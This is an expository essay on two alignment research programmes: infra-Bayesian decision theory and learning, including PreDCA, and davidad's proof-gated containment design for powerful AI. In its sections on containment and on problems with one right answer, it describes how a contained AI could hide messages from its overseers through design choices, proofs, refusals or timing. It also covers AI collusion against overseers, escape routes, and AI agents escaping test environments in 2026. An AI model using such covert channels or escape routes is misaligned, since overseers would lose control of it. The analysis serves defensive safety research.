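A partial hypothesis lets an agent use the regularities it understands without guessing about the rest. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post by Appel and Kosoy that launched the theory, gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is zero. An agent can learn this property even if the remaining bits come from a process too complicated for it to model.

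Suppose the agent can pay 0.45 to guess each bit in such a sequence, and receives 1 if it is right. Its credal set contains every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are zero. Over 1,000 bits, it bets only on the 500 even ones and gains 500 × 0.55 = 275, whatever the odd bits are. A Bayesian who knows the same pattern but treats the odd bits as fair coin flips will bet on those as well. If an opponent predicts the Bayesian's guesses on the odd bits and makes them all wrong, the Bayesian loses 225 of the 275 it gained on the even bits.

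Credal sets alone aren't enough once the agent has to update on an observation. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The agent sees it land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward, but doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, the agent receives 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" on tails is clearly right. The expected rewards then depend on what it plans to say if the coin lands heads:

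| Plan for heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore plan to say "tails". But if it sees heads and considers only the rewards it can still get, either answer could earn 1 or 0. The two answers then look equally good, and the agent may abandon its plan. To prevent this, it must also remember how much the tails branch, which didn't happen, contributed to its expected reward: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

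In the full theory, a hypothesis is a set of pairs, each with a weighted probability distribution λμ and a constant b that stores this value. A pair values a reward function f at

λE_μ[f] + b,

and the agent again uses the lowest value in the set. When the set contains only one pair, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

### Regret bounds

So far the agent has known which hypothesis is true. A learner has to find out, and regret measures what that costs. In a robust bandit, a problem that Kosoy introduced, the learner chooses an action x in each of T rounds. For each action, the true hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions over outcomes. An adversary picks one from the set, and the learner then sees an outcome y and receives a reward r(x, y). If V* is the best worst-case reward that an agent could secure in each round by knowing the true hypothesis, the regret is

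R_T = T·V* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

A regret bound limits this quantity for every hypothesis in the class and every adversary. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, proved such a bound under these conditions:

- The possible actions form a ball in a space with any number of dimensions, and so do the possible outcomes.
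- The reward is a linear function of action and outcome, and the learner knows it.
- Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the average outcome to the action. They may fix one part of the outcome and leave the rest to the adversary, but every action must have some possible outcome that satisfies them.
- The solutions to the equations don't come too close to merely touching the edge of the ball of outcomes.

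Their learner's regret is then of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Ignoring the other factors, its regret over a million rounds is about 1,000 units of reward, or 0.001 per round. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

The learner keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that summarises the combinations of action and average outcome it has seen. It scores each action by its worst possible outcome, but gives less weight to outcomes far outside the region, which makes it optimistic about actions it knows little about. It repeats the best-scoring action until the average outcome is too far from the region, then enlarges the region and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T, so damaging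 surprises become rare. The learner doesn't need to discover options that the adversary never uses.

Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker bound of order T^(2/3), which allows a regret of about 10,000 over a million rounds. They report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then improved the bound to √T using their accumulated notes.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means it has no efficient algorithm unless a large class of problems thought to be hard can also be solved efficiently. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general shape with flat faces. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best action is easy but learning is hard.

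*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) covers a much wider range of problems, including tasks with many steps, by treating a plan for a whole episode as one action. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, the algorithm's regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithms. The algorithm isn't efficient, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient one could also achieve regret that grows as √T.

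For safety, the most restrictive assumption may be that the learner can always recover from its mistakes. In a robust bandit, each round starts afresh and a bad outcome does limited harm. An optimistic learner tries unfamiliar actions to see what they do, which would be reckless if one of them could kill everyone. Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake a trap. Kosoy's earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning dealt with traps by letting the agent hand some decisions to a human adviser, which helps as long as the adviser can recognise the danger.

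### How cautious the agent has to be

Appel and Kosoy argue that low regret also makes an agent take advantage of an environment that isn't hostile, which answers the objection that an agent preparing for the worst will do very little. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose the coin's chance of heads always stays between 0.55 and 0.6. The hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.6" is true but only justifies declining the 0.45 bet. The narrower hypothesis "between 0.55 and 0.6" is also true and guarantees a gain of 0.10. If the agent has both hypotheses and sees the flips, low regret requires it to start betting.

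Without a narrower hypothesis, the agent stays cautious forever. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one test, the chance of a reward could vary between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first of two levers and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. The agent always pulled the second, for a guaranteed average of 0.4, and would have continued even if the first had paid more for a long time. (A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.)

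Another experiment measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better lever occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, it had a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent that knew the 99% figure and always took the action with the highest expected reward. A similar Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% of worlds were risky had a catastrophe rate of 65% and a median regret of about 610.

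When only 1% of worlds were actually risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided every catastrophe, while the Bayesian had a catastrophe rate of 1.5%. Whether this safety justifies the higher regret depends on how bad a catastrophe is and how much anyone trusts the prior. The regret of Aryal and colleagues' agent also grows in proportion to time, so it doesn't achieve the theory's √T bounds.

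In another test, the agent faced Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). The agent correctly took only the closed box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

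### Infrafunctions

The same worst-case reasoning can apply to goals. An infrafunction represents uncertainty about the right utility function as a set of candidates, and scores a policy by the lowest expected utility any candidate gives it.

Quantilizers are a special case. Suppose the designers believe only that the true utility function differs from the one they wrote down, U, by at most ε on average over the base distribution. If utilities have no lower limit, an agent that maximises the worst case is a quantilizer that also chooses its own q, by maximising

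E_Q[U] − ε/q.

This is Carey's guarantee for hidden losses, with ε in place of k.

For the agent that maintains the electricity grid's software, an average error of 0.5 points makes q = 0.04 the best choice, with a guaranteed score of about 67.6. If the average error may be 2 points, the agent should optimise less, with q = 0.2 and a guaranteed score of about 54. Other sets of candidates give different behaviour. For example, if a designer allowed large errors only in unfamiliar situations, the agent would avoid those situations.

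But somebody still has to justify ε. One commenter pointed out that measuring how well U works under the base distribution requires running that behaviour many times, including its most dangerous parts.

### PreDCA

Kosoy's proposal for finding the right goal is PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance). The AI would work out which agents brought it into existence and then help them get what they want. Unlike QACI, PreDCA doesn't require anyone to answer questions in a hypothetical week.

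The first step is to define what it means for the physical world to run a program, whether on a computer or in a brain. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism for this purpose, and Kosoy explains it in AXRP's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Hypotheses in this framework cover the state of the universe and the results of computations. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe's physical state depends on the program's output.

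An agent is a precursor of the AI if the AI would not be running had that agent followed some other policy. This definition could include people who had little to do with the project, and perhaps animals or hostile agents outside our world. The AI therefore also needs a way to classify precursors and pick out the people it should serve.

To infer what a precursor wants, the AI gives each possible utility function U a weight proportional to

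2^(−K(U)) / p(U).

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. p(U) is the probability that a randomly drawn policy would score at least as high on U as the person's actual policy. A utility function therefore gets more weight if it is simple and if the person is unusually good at achieving it.

Suppose the goal "keep the garden alive" takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in a billion would achieve it as well as a gardener does. The goal "keep the garden alive and impress the neighbours" takes 30 bits, and one random policy in ten billion would achieve it as well as she does. The second goal fits her behaviour ten times better, but its 10 extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024, so the first goal gets about 100 times as much weight. A function that rewarded exactly what she did would fit perfectly, but if simpler policies are more likely to be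 drawn, the bits needed to describe her behaviour roughly cancel that advantage.

The formula assumes that people are good at getting what they want. If the gardener overwaters her plants because she misunderstands what they need, the AI may infer that she likes wet soil. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations can't by itself separate a person's values from their mistakes. PreDCA adds the assumption of competence, which is least reliable for the difficult, unfamiliar choices that a superhuman AI would have to make on people's behalf.

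A further difficulty is that agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism can never prefer that fewer computations run. If experiences are computations, these agents cannot directly prefer that some suffering never occur, as many people do. The AI also needs a rule for combining the wishes of people who disagree.

### The distance from trained networks

Today's AI systems are large neural networks, and nobody has shown that any of them satisfies the conditions of an infra-Bayesian theorem. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that handled a few actions and a small set of hypotheses, but they leave open how to extend it to larger problems or combine it with neural networks.

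Kosoy doesn't think making language-model agents safer is a viable route to aligned AI. She has called physicalist superimitation, a later name for the PreDCA approach, her best guess at how to build aligned AI, but she thinks researchers must complete the theory of agents before they can be confident about any design. She won't speculate publicly about practical approximations to infra-Bayesianism because she considers the information dangerous to spread.

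Kosoy and Pathak call their 2026 result a small step towards the efficient learners that alignment may need. It counters the objection that infra-Bayesian learning must always be too inefficient, but only for a narrow class of problems and with the reward function given in advance. If developers reach superhuman AI by training ever larger networks, they may do so long before the theory applies to systems like theirs.

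## davidad's design: a contained AI whose outputs must carry proofs

Davidad's design treats a powerful AI as dangerous, contains it, and releases its outputs only with a proof that they are safe. The design doesn't need a theory of how large neural networks learn. In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compared such an AI to uranium, which is also unsafe but can do useful work inside a properly engineered vessel.

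The vessel's output is an artefact, such as a piece of software, an engineering design or a small neural network that does one job. The large AI does the hard work of finding the artefact but stays inside the vessel.

### From world model to working controller

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, his thesis for the ARIA programme, suggested electricity grids as an early use. Suppose a grid operator wants a better controller for its batteries. In this invented case, the work would go roughly as follows:

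1. Engineers and AI assistants write a world model of the grid, including how demand varies and how often power lines fail. Where nobody can justify a single probability, the model contains a range. Teams of people audit the result.
2. They write a specification in the language of the model. For example, the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours must be at most one in a million, whichever values in those ranges turn out to be right.
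3. A powerful AI in containment trains a small neural network to run the batteries and searches for a proof that the network meets the specification.
4. The AI returns the network with a proof certificate, which a small trusted program can check.
5. The gatekeeper checks the certificate. If the check fails, the network stays inside, and the AI gets an error message or a counterexample and tries again.
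6. The operator installs the network for a day. Monitors compare the incoming data with the model's assumptions, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the two stop matching.

The world model is necessary because the specification is about blackouts, which happen on the grid and not in the network. Without it, the engineers could prove only facts about the network's inputs and outputs, for example, that a small change in a sensor reading never causes a large change in the network's commands.

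Dalrymple uses "gatekeeper" for the whole assembly, which includes three adapted versions of a frontier AI model. One helps to write world models and specifications, another searches for proofs, and the third becomes a network that is easy to verify. Nobody has to trust the one that searches for proofs, since a false proof fails the check. The one that helps with the world model is a bigger worry, because the check doesn't cover whether the world model matches the real grid. People have to find those mistakes.

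*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) implies that no algorithmic gatekeeper can be both sound, meaning it blocks every dangerous program, and complete, meaning it blocks only dangerous ones. This holds for any non-trivial set of dangerous programs of the kind the paper considers. A gatekeeper that was both could decide which programs are dangerous, and no algorithm can do that in general. A finite blacklist isn't even sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

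Davidad's design gives up completeness. Its gatekeeper blocks any output without a valid proof, including safe controllers that the AI couldn't prove safe. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out his design, but it does mean that some useful outputs will never be released.

The one-day limit in the example follows a suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues, who point out that a shorter period makes the proof easier. When the period ends, the system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A controller that passes every day for ten years, with each day's blackout risk limited to one in a million, could still have a total blackout risk of nearly 0.4%.

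The backup matters because operators can't safely switch off some systems. Disabling a self-driving car's controller at speed would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop. Dalrymple wants the backup to have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations, even if it performs worse. But monitoring helps only if the sensors show the problem in time to act. A heatwave that pushes demand beyond the model's limits over several hours would probably give the operator enough warning, but a fault that destroys a transformer in a second would not.

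### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

Safeguarded AI is one programme in a larger family. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. There may be several models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them. The definition has three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
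- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should err on the side of including too many possibilities.

In a simple case, let M be the set of world models that people consider possible and let p be the highest acceptable risk. The verifier then has to establish that

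P_m(the system violates the specification) ≤ p for every model m in M.

The guarantee may be a full proof, a bound on a probability or, in weaker versions, an estimate that becomes correct with enough computation.

The third condition is demanding, but it covers only effects that are relevant to the specification. If the grid operator's specification covers blackouts but not fires, the model can leave out battery temperature. A controller that prevents blackouts by overheating the batteries could then satisfy all three conditions.

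The definition doesn't specify how to make the AI or what kind of container to use, so a controller designed by hand could qualify. Davidad adds the container because he wants to use AIs that might actively look for ways to do harm.

### The Open Agency Architecture and its narrower successor

The original version was much more ambitious. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), davidad asked how an AI could help end the "acute risk period" without creating a worse danger itself. This period is the time when somebody might cause a catastrophe with advanced AI. He proposed separating three jobs that a single AI agent might otherwise do: learning about the world and about what people want, planning, and acting.

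For the first job, AI "modellers" would propose pieces of a formal model of the world, which people would review much as programmers review code. Some of them would look for futures that the model allows but that people would find very surprising. AI "elicitors" would help people express their wishes in the same formal language, and some of them would look for futures that meet every stated wish but that people would hate.

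Next, reinforcement learning would train many policies inside the model, while a verified simulator exposed each one to the worst cases the model allows. A bargaining program would calculate how well each policy served each group of stakeholders and select a compromise. The stakeholders would read reports on the chosen policy and on what was likely to happen without it, then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted vote.

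The winning policy would work at a high level and delegate tasks to short-lived narrow agents. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* gives the example of a one-week limit for the top-level policy and a one-minute limit for each narrow agent. An agent that kept running past its limit would get negative reward, which amounts to a shutdown timer. Davidad had suggested that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy decades. A one-week limit would let people reverse a bad decision much sooner, although a policy with worldwide powers could still do some permanent damage in a week.

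In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad proposed to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than encode everything people value. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* compares this to protecting your hearing by keeping music below 80 decibels, which doesn't require understanding music.

The 2024 thesis kept the sequence of modelling, proof and deployment but reduced the scale. Dalrymple promised a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks, rather than a policy for the planet. Scientists had to already understand the field in principle and be able to predict it reasonably well, and there had to be an existing method to compare against. The safety specifications would focus on harm that might come from within the system itself.

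The narrower version is much safer to try, because a mistake in a grid controller would affect only one grid. It also does less to answer davidad's original question, because a reliable grid controller wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. According to the thesis, the tools should later become useful as a defence against rogue AIs. The technical requirements also keep some of the original ambition, because the modelling language has to connect different fields, so that a model of an epidemic can show how a lockdown would change the demand for electricity.

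### Problems with only one right answer

An artefact can meet its specification and still contain something nobody asked for. Suppose people ask a contained superintelligence to design a protective mask with a certain cost, weight and filtering efficiency. Many designs would meet these requirements, so the AI could pick one with a message engraved in its surface. The message might be instructions for another AI or an attempt to manipulate the engineers.

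If N designs are acceptable, the AI can send up to log₂ N bits of information by choosing among them. For example, if the mask's surface has 1,000 tiny points that can each be high or low without affecting performance, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable designs. The AI can then send 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text.

Davidad's solution, which he described to The Cognitive Revolution, is to ask only for answers that are provably unique. People add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers that they don't much care about, such as making the surface as smooth as possible and its curvature as uniform as possible. Each tiebreaker applies only to the designs that the earlier ones left equal:

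D₀ = all designs that meet the requirements,

Dₖ = the designs in Dₖ₋₁ that do best on tiebreaker k.

The AI has to prove that the last set contains exactly one design and that it has returned that design. In the simple example, two tiebreakers are enough. Choosing the smoothest masks leaves the two with every point at the same height, and choosing the one that uses less material leaves only the mask with every point low. A real mask could vary in many more ways, so it needs the long list of tiebreakers.

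Davidad argues that a unique answer gives the AI no power, because it can only give the answer or withhold it. But by the formula, choosing between the answer and silence still carries one bit. If people asked 100 questions, the pattern of answers and refusals could carry 100 bits, and the AI's response times could carry more. People could reduce the information the AI can send by releasing answers at fixed times and stopping after an unexpected refusal.

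The AI could also hide a message in its choice of proof, since there are usually many ways to prove that a mask is correct, even if only one mask is. It would therefore be safer for a program to check the proof and then delete it, without any person or other AI reading it. That program would also need to be free of bugs that a specially written proof could exploit, which is one reason davidad wants a checker small enough to verify.

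A specification with only one correct answer leaves the contained AI no freedom, but that answer can still be harmful. If nobody specified that the mask's material must be safe to breathe through for eight hours, the single best design may be toxic. Someone who wanted a weapon could ask for the single best weapon. An AI assistant that helped write the tiebreakers might have chosen them so that the one correct design had a particular flaw.

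Uniqueness requires the hard optimisation that quantilizers are meant to avoid. If the tiebreaker is smoothness, the AI has to return the smoothest mask possible, which might fit badly on a human face. Tiebreakers that people consider unimportant can become important when pushed to an extreme. The proof is also harder, since the AI has to rule out every other design as well as show that its own is adequate. For software, the obvious tiebreaker is to ask for the shortest program, but there is no general method for proving that a program is the shortest one that does its job.

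When a problem has too many possible answers for tiebreakers to be practical, davidad has suggested using randomness instead, though he had not worked out the details. The AI's artefact would use certified random numbers to choose among correct behaviours. A proof would show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its choices and a reference distribution based on all the correct behaviours stays within a set limit. That bound would restrict how much information the AI could send by biasing the choice.

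In another of davidad's mask examples, a superintelligent AI runs a factory that builds mask factories all over the world, and people want proof that its robots make only masks and never drones. This is easier than proving that the AI is benevolent, because the proof only has to cover what the factory can make.

### What has to be true

Davidad listed four assumptions behind the Open Agency Architecture:

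- The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis assumes that people can train a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of people can fully understand it. The model would be infra-Bayesian.
- The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis assumes that people can find a set of understandable warning signs in the model such that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely. It must also be feasible to keep them there.
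- The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis assumes that a verified program can establish reliable bounds on what a trained policy will do, and that this becomes possible soon enough for developers to prefer the method.
- The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis assumes that developers can train capable agents to work within a time limit without making their influence permanent.

The narrower programme needs local versions of these, such as an accurate model of one grid. Both the narrower programme and the broader one also assume that the container holds, that the checker is correct, and that the system people install is the one they verified.

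Davidad thought that if any of the four hypotheses was false, people would find out before deployment, which would make the project "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, because if the AI can't find proofs, the gatekeeper lets nothing out. It is less convincing for the first two hypotheses. People might fail to produce a world model, which would be a flop, but they might also produce one that passes every review and is wrong about something important. Proofs based on it would still pass verification, and people would learn of the error only after deployment.

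His main protection against this is to use a set of many models at once. A commenter on his post explained the idea with a common test task in alignment research: put two strawberries on a plate, identical cell by cell but not molecule by molecule, and do nothing else of significance. The policy must succeed with high probability in every model. If a hostile AI proposes a policy with a hidden harmful effect, the effect should appear in at least one model, and the proof will fail. The set also has to be small enough that some useful policy can pass.

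The same commenter pointed out that the search for a policy puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. The commenter wanted a small working example in which only suitably mild policies satisfy the theorem, and understood davidad to agree that one should be possible.

Davidad partly addressed the worry that several AIs might cooperate against their overseers. He thought two superintelligent AIs in a debate would almost certainly collude, but that large, carefully designed groups could make collusion very unlikely. Where possible, he would use AIs only to speed up algorithms that give correct results no matter how bad the AIs' suggestions are.

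### Is containment the easy part?

Davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that containment is the easy part of the plan. He thinks people could build containers that a superintelligence couldn't escape for at least another 20 or 30 years, after which unknown physics might become a concern. He also expects AI companies to develop most of the necessary security anyway, to protect their models from spies. RAND, an American research organisation, has a scale of security levels for this purpose. Davidad said nobody can reach the top level, five, with current technology, but that it should be possible in a few years.

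Protecting a model from spies and keeping it contained both involve controlling what gets out. But unlike a spy, the AI starts inside the system and may have months to study it. The commercial incentives also differ. Competition gives a company a reason to guard its model's weights, but the company makes money by letting the model browse the internet, run programs and work on customers' computers.

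Mathematics can establish part of what a container needs. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified PocketFlow, a small software framework through which language models take actions. Their proof makes no assumptions about the AI's motives or ability. It allows the AI to request any action at any step and shows that

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every step i.

Here sᵢ is the framework's state, aᵢ is the action the AI requests, eᵢ is the effect the framework produces, and sᵢ₊₁ is the next state. The policy Π defines which combinations of these are acceptable. For instance, if the AI asks to send a file to a forbidden address, the framework must produce no effect.

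The proof starts with a simple abstract machine that obeys the policy whatever the AI requests. It then shows that every step of the real framework matches a step of the abstract machine, in a way that preserves the policy. Since the two also start in matching states, the real framework obeys the policy at every later step.

The theorem assumes that the AI can affect the outside world only through the verified interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. They don't prove anything about the operating system or the hardware, and they have to trust the policy and the tools that checked the proof. The sandboxes that developers normally use to isolate programs have been audited but not formally verified. As an example of what audits can miss, Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and could give a program more privileges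 than it should have.

Verifying more of the software would help, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. They describe a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to extend the proofs to sensors, memory and processors, and to use a protocol guaranteed to reveal tampering.

AI agents escaped from ordinary test environments in 2026. This is evidence against expecting developers to contain their AIs well by default, though it doesn't show that a formally verified container would fail.

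Containment may still be easier than the rest of the plan. "Nothing leaves except through this interface" is far simpler to write in mathematics than "nobody comes to harm", and engineers can test a container before putting anything dangerous in it. But the proofs about masks and grids protect people only while the container holds, because an AI that finds another way out can bypass the gatekeeper.

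Some AIs in the design also work outside the container. The assistants that help write world models and specifications have to talk with people, which davidad thinks people must not do with a hostile superintelligence. He expects these assistants to be at or near human level. Their work still determines what the proofs mean, so the design relies on audits, interpretability or another method that works near human level to make sure the assistants aren't misleading the people they help.

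## The world model and the safety specification

A proof that a grid controller is safe shows only that the controller meets a written definition of safety in a model of the grid. The program that checks the proof does not check the model or the definition, so people have to judge them by other means.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function m that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set may contain a single distribution or be a credal set like those in infra-Bayesian theory. A safety specification is a function ψ that takes the AI's policy π and the model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the grid, ψ(π, m) could be the probability of avoiding a blackout for the next 24 hours. The verifier has to show that this number lies in a range people have agreed to permit.

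### Grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone succeeded in building it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the code contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models scientists have written |
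| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with AI help, that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with proofs that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits claims that don't depend on the outside world, such as the claim that a sorting program will put any list in order. Claims about blackouts or diseases always depend on what happens outside the computer.

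A sound abstraction, at level 4, is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed one can do. Suppose a grid model records a cable only as "cool", "hot" or "failed". If even one temperature in the cool range could lead to failure within an hour, the simplified model must allow any cool cable to fail that quickly. This overstates the risk for most cool cables, but a proof that the grid survives in the simplified model will also hold in the detailed one. Physics still isn't enough for every purpose. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain, which scientists have to find out by observation.

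One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of its customers. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For more complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having a language model write the world model as a probabilistic program, ordinary code that can include random choices. People could read and audit the code, but the researchers expect accurate prediction to be the main difficulty. Another approach is to train a network to estimate the probability of each theory given the data, P(T | D). Its estimates should improve with more computation, and people could still inspect the theories if each one had to be translatable into plain language and back with little loss.

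### Proving bounds without forecasting

Davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that people often mistake this kind of world model for a simulator. No model can predict the weather 15 years ahead. A model might still support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. (He offered this as an example of the kind of question a model should answer, and didn't claim to have such a proof.)

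A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how a bound can be easier than a forecast. Its total energy E stays constant:

½mv² + ½kx² = E,

where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so x is never more than √(2E/k). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 20 centimetres from its resting point. If the engineer's figure for the stiffness is wrong by 0.1%, a forecast of the weight's position will be half a swing out after about 1,000 swings. The 20-centimetre bound changes by a tenth of a millimetre.

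Davidad expects a superintelligent AI to build arguments of this kind for much larger systems, using energy and thermodynamics where it can. He thinks people could understand the assumptions even if they couldn't follow the proofs, because good scientific theories are short, while good engineering designs, such as computer chips, have billions of parts. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists might audit the assumptions with AI help.

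This argument is more persuasive for electricity than for economies. The laws that govern current in a cable are short, and engineers have tested them for well over a century. Nobody has a comparably short and reliable theory of how people respond to a price rise, and there is no strong reason to expect one.

### Joining models of different scale

A proof about blackouts may involve weather over hundreds of miles and electronics that react in milliseconds. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets people model these separately. Each part has a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, and the guarantee for one part supplies the assumption for the next. In an invented example, the next 24 hours on the grid might look like this:

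1. The weather model guarantees that wind power falls by more than 2 gigawatts in ten minutes with probability at most 2 in 10 million.
2. The transmission model assumes that wind power doesn't fall faster than that. It guarantees that the batteries then have to exceed their rated output with probability at most 3 in 10 million.
3. The battery model assumes that the batteries stay within their rating. It guarantees that the controller then fails to prevent a blackout with probability at most 4 in 10 million.

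A blackout requires at least one of these things to go wrong, so its probability is at most

(2 + 3 + 4) × 10⁻⁷ = 9 × 10⁻⁷,

which is just under one in a million. The sum is valid even if the failures tend to happen together, so this argument doesn't need the independence that the self-driving car's two sensors needed. A team can also replace the weather model without redoing the proof about the batteries, as long as the new model gives the same guarantee.

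The parts have to describe everything that passes between them. Hot weather raises demand and may also reduce what a battery can deliver. If the battery model treats the battery's rating as fixed, its guarantee is false on hot days, and the sum won't show the error.

Circular assumptions are another danger. The batteries may work only while the grid's frequency is steady, and the frequency may be steady only while the batteries work. Each claim would support the other even if both were false. A valid proof has to work forward in time, showing that both conditions hold at the start and that, if they have held up to a given moment, they also hold at the next.

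### Learned approximations

In davidad's plan, a proof's basic assumptions are all explicit scientific models. The proof can use neural networks if it also shows that their errors are small. He gives the example of partial differential equations such as the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. These can be very hard to solve, but if a network proposes a solution, a program can check how closely the solution satisfies the equations.

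Nearly satisfying an equation isn't the same as being close to the true solution, however. Suppose an approximate solution to an ordinary differential equation starts in the right place and violates the equation by at most η at any moment. If nearby solutions separate at a rate of at most L, the error after time t is at most

η(eᴸᵗ − 1)/L.

With η at 0.001 and L at 1 per hour, the error is below 0.002 after one hour but could be as large as 22 after ten hours. The method therefore works best over short periods, or for stable systems in which small errors shrink over time.

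Other researchers want to learn the world model and measure how wrong it is. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes agents that keep updating a learned model and an estimate of its error, while a verifier recalculates what it can still guarantee. Delgrange imagines a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because it has no data about the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data about it.

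If the learned model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε in total at every step, then after n steps

P_real(harm) ≤ P_model(harm) + nε.

A day contains 288 five-minute steps. An ε of one in a billion adds about 3 in 10 million to the day's risk, which fits within a limit of one in a million. An ε of one in a million adds nearly 3 in 10,000, which makes the guarantee useless. Without further assumptions, establishing the smaller ε from data would take billions of observations. Proving a bound on a network's error relative to an equation needs no observations, but somebody still has to show that the equation describes the grid.

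Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda, not a finished system. Delgrange acknowledges that existing error estimates are conservative and often assume that the agent has explored everywhere or that its data won't change, and neither is true of an agent that is still learning.

A good average prediction score can't replace such an estimate. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A model that predicts rewards may also fail to distinguish situations that differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, a robot with an excellent record of prediction may still hit an obstacle that it lost track of behind a shelf.

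### What ARIA wants from a modelling language

In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, published a second version of Dalrymple's thesis for the programme. The new version describes the kind of mathematical language the programme needs for world models. Scientists already have many specialised languages, including differential equations for continuous change and Markov processes for random jumps between states. The programme wants a common foundation for all of them, because a real power grid involves digital switches, continuous voltages, random weather and perhaps a neural controller.

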